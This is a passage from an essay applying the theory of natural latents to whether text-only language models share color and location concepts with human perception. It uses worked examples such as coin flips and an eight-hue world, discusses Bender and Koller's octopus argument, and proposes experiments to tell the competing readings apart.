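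Their main theorem is that if one latent, Λ, mediates between the sources, and another, Λ′, is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. This is because everything the sources share has to pass through Λ, and they share Λ′. In the approximate version, H(Λ′ | Λ) is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

For example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once we know it. The first batch's majority, heads or tails, is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority. Seeing only the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

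A second theorem concerns two agents who make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂, each using a latent that mediates between the two variables. One agent can guarantee that its latent is a function of the other's, whichever mediator the other uses, only if its own latent is natural. X₁ and X₂ each trivially mediate, so the other agent could use either one as its latent. The first agent's latent must then be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, so it satisfies redundancy.

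### Eight hues and four names

A hypothetical world has eight equally likely hues arranged in a ring. Perception reveals the hue exactly. Writers have only four color names, and each name covers two neighboring hues. Identifying a hue takes 3 bits, and identifying a name takes 2 bits. The table compares three candidates for the variable that perception and text share, with all figures in bits.

| Candidate | Size | Left unknown by perception | Left unknown by text | Dependence left between the sources |
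|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hue | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Name category | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm or cool | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The exact hue satisfies mediation because it explains all the agreement between perception and text, but it fails redundancy by one bit because the name leaves two possible hues. Whether the color is warm or cool can be determined from either source, so it satisfies redundancy. It fails mediation because, among the warm colors, we can still use perception to predict which of the two warm names the writer will use. Of the three candidates, only the name category meets both conditions.

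These figures follow a rule that *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) derives for any two sources. If each redundancy error is measured as the information about the latent that one source adds to the other, the two errors sum to the latent's size, minus the information the sources share, plus the mediation error. For the exact hue, this gives 3 − 2 + 0 = 1. A latent larger than the shared information must therefore contain something that one source cannot supply.

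Each hue belongs to one category, but a category can contain several hues. A sighted person could therefore learn exactly what a reader in this world means by a name, while the reader could never recover the differences between hues that share a name.

Real color names overlap, and even a little overlap can leave hue and name with nothing in common under the exact definition. Suppose writers use a neighboring category's name for 1 percent of patches. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows the effect by drawing a line between every hue and name that can occur together. A variable that both sources determine with certainty must have the same value at both ends of each line. Without overlap, the lines form four separate clusters, one per category, and the variable can differ between them. With overlap, the lines connect all the hues and names, so the variable must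 be a constant.

The approximate definition of a natural latent still applies when there is some overlap. With 1 percent overlap, the name category has a redundancy error of 0.09 bits and a mediation error of 0.01 bits. With 10 percent, the errors are 0.57 and 0.10 bits, so the name still carries most of the category's 2 bits. We should therefore treat "natural latent" as a matter of degree when applying it to color words.

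The evidence on color and place resembles the eight-hue world at first sight. Abdou and colleagues found that color words matched CIELAB mainly in their broad groups, with inconsistent order within groups. Much of the world map that probes recover from Llama-2 comes from information about which country a place is in. Text and perception may share only coarse categories, with finer distinctions available only through perception.

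### One patch or a whole corpus

However, the analogy has a serious flaw. In the eight-hue world, the latent is the color of one patch and the text is one word. A text-only model learns from a whole corpus, and the experiments on color words usually test for the arrangement of the names, which is a different variable from the color of a single patch.

Whether a natural latent exists can depend on the number of observations. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) compares three flips of a biased coin with 1,000. The bias mediates between the flips in both cases, but a single flip cannot reveal it, and no other variable meets both conditions for a natural latent over the three flips. If we divide the 1,000 flips into two batches of 500, either batch gives a good estimate of the bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent over the two batches.

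Four color names can be arranged around a ring in three different orders, ignoring rotations and mirror images, so someone who knows nothing about the order has 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Suppose that writers sometimes mention two of the names together, and that they pair opposite names 20 percent of the time instead of the 33 percent expected by chance. One such passage reduces the uncertainty only to 1.52 bits, but 100 passages reduce it to about 0.03 bits. A person who looks at the hues sees the order directly. Perception and the corpus therefore give nearly the same information about the order, even though no passage reveals the exact hue of anything.

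There is only one human color space, so its layout is uncertain only to someone who doesn't know it yet. The theory still applies, because Wentworth and Lorell's agents assign probabilities to whatever they don't know. To a new model, the layout is unknown in the same sense as the bias of a coin before any flips.

Whether the layout is a natural latent depends on how precisely we define it. The exact co-occurrence counts of a corpus would not be a natural latent, because another corpus would have slightly different counts. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023) describes the same problem with a die. An estimate of the die's bias is approximately a natural latent over many rolls, but the exact frequencies are not, because they let us deduce the last roll from all the others.

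Even unlimited text would leave a small amount of information missing. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* considers two people who each watch a long, separate run of rolls of the same die. The die's bias fully explains why their runs look alike. But seeing the other run would double either person's sample and halve the variance of their estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias however long the runs are. The same problem would affect the exact distances between color names, but not their order. The missing information concerns only the last digits of an estimate, so it cannot explain errors as large as those in the studies of color words. The coarseness of color names cannot explain them either, because each name has its own place in the layout. Secondary meanings and stock phrases are more likely causes.

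The experiments in earlier sections therefore bear on different variables:

| Experiment | Variable |
|---|---|
| Naming a color chip from its code (Imel and Zaslavsky) | the category of one patch |
| Matching photographs with captions (Yin and colleagues) | the content of one scene |
| Comparing color words with CIELAB (Abdou and colleagues) | the layout of the names |
| Matching 93 colors without labels (Kawakita and colleagues) | the layout of colors in fine detail |
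| Probing place names (Gurnee and Tegmark) | the location of one place, learned from the whole corpus |

A model could do well on one of these and badly on another without any contradiction.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorem on translation requires two agents who agree about both sources. A text-only model makes no predictions about perception, so the theorem does not apply directly to a language model and a sighted person when the sources are perception and text. We can apply it to two parts of a corpus, which both can predict, but then neither source is perceptual. We can also take the joint probabilities to be those of a researcher who observes both sources. In that case, the two conditions describe what can be recovered from text, not what any particular model has learned.

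Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to converge on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary of one source that keeps everything relevant to the other, so a system with limited capacity would benefit from storing it. They present this expectation as an intuition about optimized systems, not as something the theorems prove.

The requirement of identical predictions is also strict, because two agents whose predictions are close by a standard measure can still have completely different latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example in which two agents predict the output of a channel that carries a million random bits. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. By the standard measure, their predictions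 are only about 50 bits apart, tiny compared with a million. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire message, while the second agent's is empty.

This example is artificial, and language models probably don't differ from sighted readers in this way. A later addition to the post proves a weaker guarantee for one way of constructing the latents, but the bound loosens as the number of variables grows. Still, we cannot infer from good predictions alone that a language model shares a person's concepts.

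### Can text inherit structure by copying?

The best argument that text merely describes perception is that people see things before they write about them, and their eyes have already discarded most of the physical detail by then. For example, a suitable mixture of red and green light looks the same as pure yellow light, so writers call both "yellow", although an instrument can tell them apart. Human vision also produces the ring of hues, since wavelengths don't form a ring. If that ring appears in a text-only model, the simplest explanation is that it came from the vision of the people who wrote the text.

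This explains where the structure came from, but the structure can still be a shared latent. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* opens with a case of deliberate copying. Alice draws random green and purple lines. She copies the picture, erases the purple lines from the copy, and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent over the two finished pictures because they can be read off either one and, once we know them, Alice's purple lines don't help us predict Bob's.

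The eight-hue world works the same way. A person sees a hue and writes down its name, so the text only describes what someone perceived, yet the name category still meets both conditions. Copying is one of the easiest ways to produce redundancy, so even if text only copies perception, the two can still share a latent.

One argument for the shared-latent reading is that a latent affecting many words can shape a corpus even if nobody writes about the latent itself. Writers describe sunsets, fruit and paint, but very few set out to describe the distances between hues. If the layout of color names emerges from millions of descriptions of other things, no single description contained it. Similarly, Karkada and colleagues found that the circle of months survives the deletion of all direct links between months, because so many other words depend on the season.

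This is a good argument against the idea that a model merely repeats statements about color similarity. It is weaker against the broader idea that text describes perception, because each description may still have come from someone who saw the colors.

### What the readings disagree about

Both readings predict that we can recover the latent from either perception or text, whether text shares it with perception or copied it from perception. They differ on which variable we have to know before perception and text stop predicting each other.

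Suppose that in the eight-hue world, odd lighting makes a person see the hue across the nearest category boundary 10 percent of the time, and the person writes the name of the hue they saw. Even if we know the true hue of the surface, perception gives 0.47 bits of information about the text, because both contain the same mistake. The mediator between perception and text is therefore the perceived hue, not the true hue.

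Suppose instead that the text comes from a paint factory that labels surfaces by their pigments, with independent mistakes 10 percent of the time. Once we know the true hue, we can learn nothing more from the factory's label about what the person saw, because the two are related only through the true hue. The text matches the true color equally often in both cases, so a measure of accuracy could not distinguish them.

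The two readings thus disagree about which variable accounts for the link between perception and text. The strong form of the shared-latent reading holds that perception and text are nearly independent after conditioning on a property of the world. The description reading holds that text still follows perception where perception departs from the world, and that the two become independent only after conditioning on a variable inside the perceiver.

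The people in an experiment are rarely the people who wrote the corpus. One person's mistakes will not appear in another's writing, so individual mistakes cannot distinguish the two readings. That leaves the features that most people's vision shares, such as seeing certain mixtures of light as identical or finding purple similar to both red and blue.

A strong statistical match can't show whether text merely describes perception, either. If perception causes the text and passes on only the name category, the probabilities are the same as if the category were a common cause of perception and text. Both conditions are symmetric between the two sources, so they can't show which came first. We would have to change something, such as the writers' eyes, and see whether the text changes.

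### Color depends on a perceiver and location does not

Location is the better case for a latent in the world, because text can carry information about distances that no one perceived. Travel times in a railway timetable reflect distance because trains take longer to go farther, and a port's records list nearby ports more often because shipping goods farther costs more.

Location is not a complete natural latent over text and perception. Even if we know roughly where a town is, photographs of it and articles about it will still agree about whether it is rich, old or beside the sea. Approximate location therefore doesn't explain all their agreement, so it doesn't mediate. Exact coordinates might come closer to mediating, but text rarely determines them. The main theorem can still apply to approximate location, because it requires only redundancy from the variable being recovered. If both sources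 reveal approximate location, any latent that explains all the agreement between them must also determine approximate location.

For color, the latent that text and vision share could be a human category, such as "green". A camera can record this category too, but only because it imitates human eyes. The obvious candidate in the physical world, the spectrum of light that a surface reflects, fails redundancy badly because neither text nor human vision reveals it. Vision reduces the spectrum to the responses of three kinds of cone cell.

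Human color categories aren't necessarily arbitrary. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* discusses laws, which exist only because people made them. If police, courts and citizens mostly agree on the laws, an alien could learn them by observing any large group of people, and couldn't change them by thinking about them differently. Human color space seems similar. An alien with different eyes could find it both in how people sort paint chips and in how they write, and would have good reason to treat it as a real variable.

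However, that variable would be a fact about people. For color, the two readings are largely the same, because the latent that text shares with perception is itself part of human perception. They differ for location, because a text-only model's map could come from distances that affected the text directly or from people's beliefs about where places are.

The theory also does not yet fully account for the word "red". In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the color of a single bicycle is redundant across small patches of a picture because almost any patch reveals it. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) starts from the harder question of what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car. It proves a theorem with that question in mind but leaves the connection to color for later. A full account of color words would need that connection, since a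 corpus uses "red" for markers, cars and sunsets.

### Does a shared latent connect words to things?

The best-known argument against meaning in text-only models is a thought experiment in Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). An octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When a bear attacks one islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate.

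This conclusion is compatible with a shared latent, because the octopus can have the whole layout and lack grounding for every word in it. If it has learned the order of the four color names around the ring, it still doesn't know which name belongs to which hues. The ring of names fits onto the ring of hues in eight ways (four rotations and the mirror image of each). Learning what one name refers to leaves two of the eight, and learning what a neighboring name refers to leaves one.

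The theory itself has the same limit. Two natural latents over the same sources are equivalent, meaning each determines the other, but the theory doesn't specify how to translate between them. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

In *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus*, Anders Søgaard (2023) replies to Bender and Koller that the dictionary may be recoverable too. If the statistics of concepts are stable across languages and senses, their irregularities could show which word goes with which thing. Real color space is less symmetric than a ring of equally spaced hues, so this is possible in principle. The experiments that match images and captions without paired examples support the idea for everyday scenes. But the algorithm in those experiments had access to the images, and the octopus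 could not run it without something to match its words against.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and that reference is not required. By their account, knowing that orange lies between red and yellow is part of knowing what "orange" means. Bender and Koller would count that knowledge as form rather than meaning. The disagreement is about what counts as meaning, so better measurements of the layout won't resolve it.

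### Tests that would separate the readings

Geometric order alone does not support either reading over the other. Karkada and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models arranged their representations of words in a grid after reading a prompt that contained a random walk over that grid. The grid had no perceptual counterpart, so a model can evidently build a spatial layout from arbitrary sequences of words. A useful test needs cases where perception and the world differ.

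Researchers could test where a model's map of locations comes from by checking it for mistakes that people commonly make. Reno is west of San Diego, but many people think it is east because Nevada is east of California. If the model's map contains the same error, the map may come from what people believe. If it places Reno correctly, the location probably reached the text in some other way, such as through travel times or printed coordinates. However, a model that encoded only each city's state would also place Reno too far east, so the test would need mistakes that state and country labels cannot explain.

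A model could also be trained on text chosen for how it was produced, such as timetables, freight records and instrument logs, with stated coordinates and descriptions of places removed. A good map from this text would show that distance affects language without anyone having to perceive it. The equivalent for color might use pigment formulas and chemical inventories. If text merely describes perception, the ring of hues should be much weaker in a model trained on them, or missing.

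Work on natural latents suggests a way to test which parts of a layout are shared. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026) analyzes sources with many correlated components, assuming that every variable is Gaussian (normally distributed). The best shared latent keeps the strongly correlated components and drops the weak ones. As the sources overlap less, components should disappear one at a time rather than all weakening together. Researchers could check whether color words match human color space closely on a few broad components and not at all on the rest. The author warns that the real world is not even approximately Gaussian, so failing to find this pattern would count more against the simplified model than against a shared latent. Finding it would not show whether the text had copied those components from perception.

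Simulated writers would provide the most direct test, because an experimenter could change their eyes without changing the world they see. One group would have three color sensors like those in human eyes, and the other would have sensors tuned to different wavelengths, perhaps including ultraviolet. Both groups would look at the same simulated fruit, skies and rocks and write about them using their own color names. The experimenter would train a separate set of word vectors on each group's text and compare how the color names are arranged. If each arrangement matched its writers' sensors wherever the two groups' sensors disagreed, this would favor the view that text describes perception. Any structure the two arrangements shared would have to come from the objects or from something the two kinds of eye have in common.
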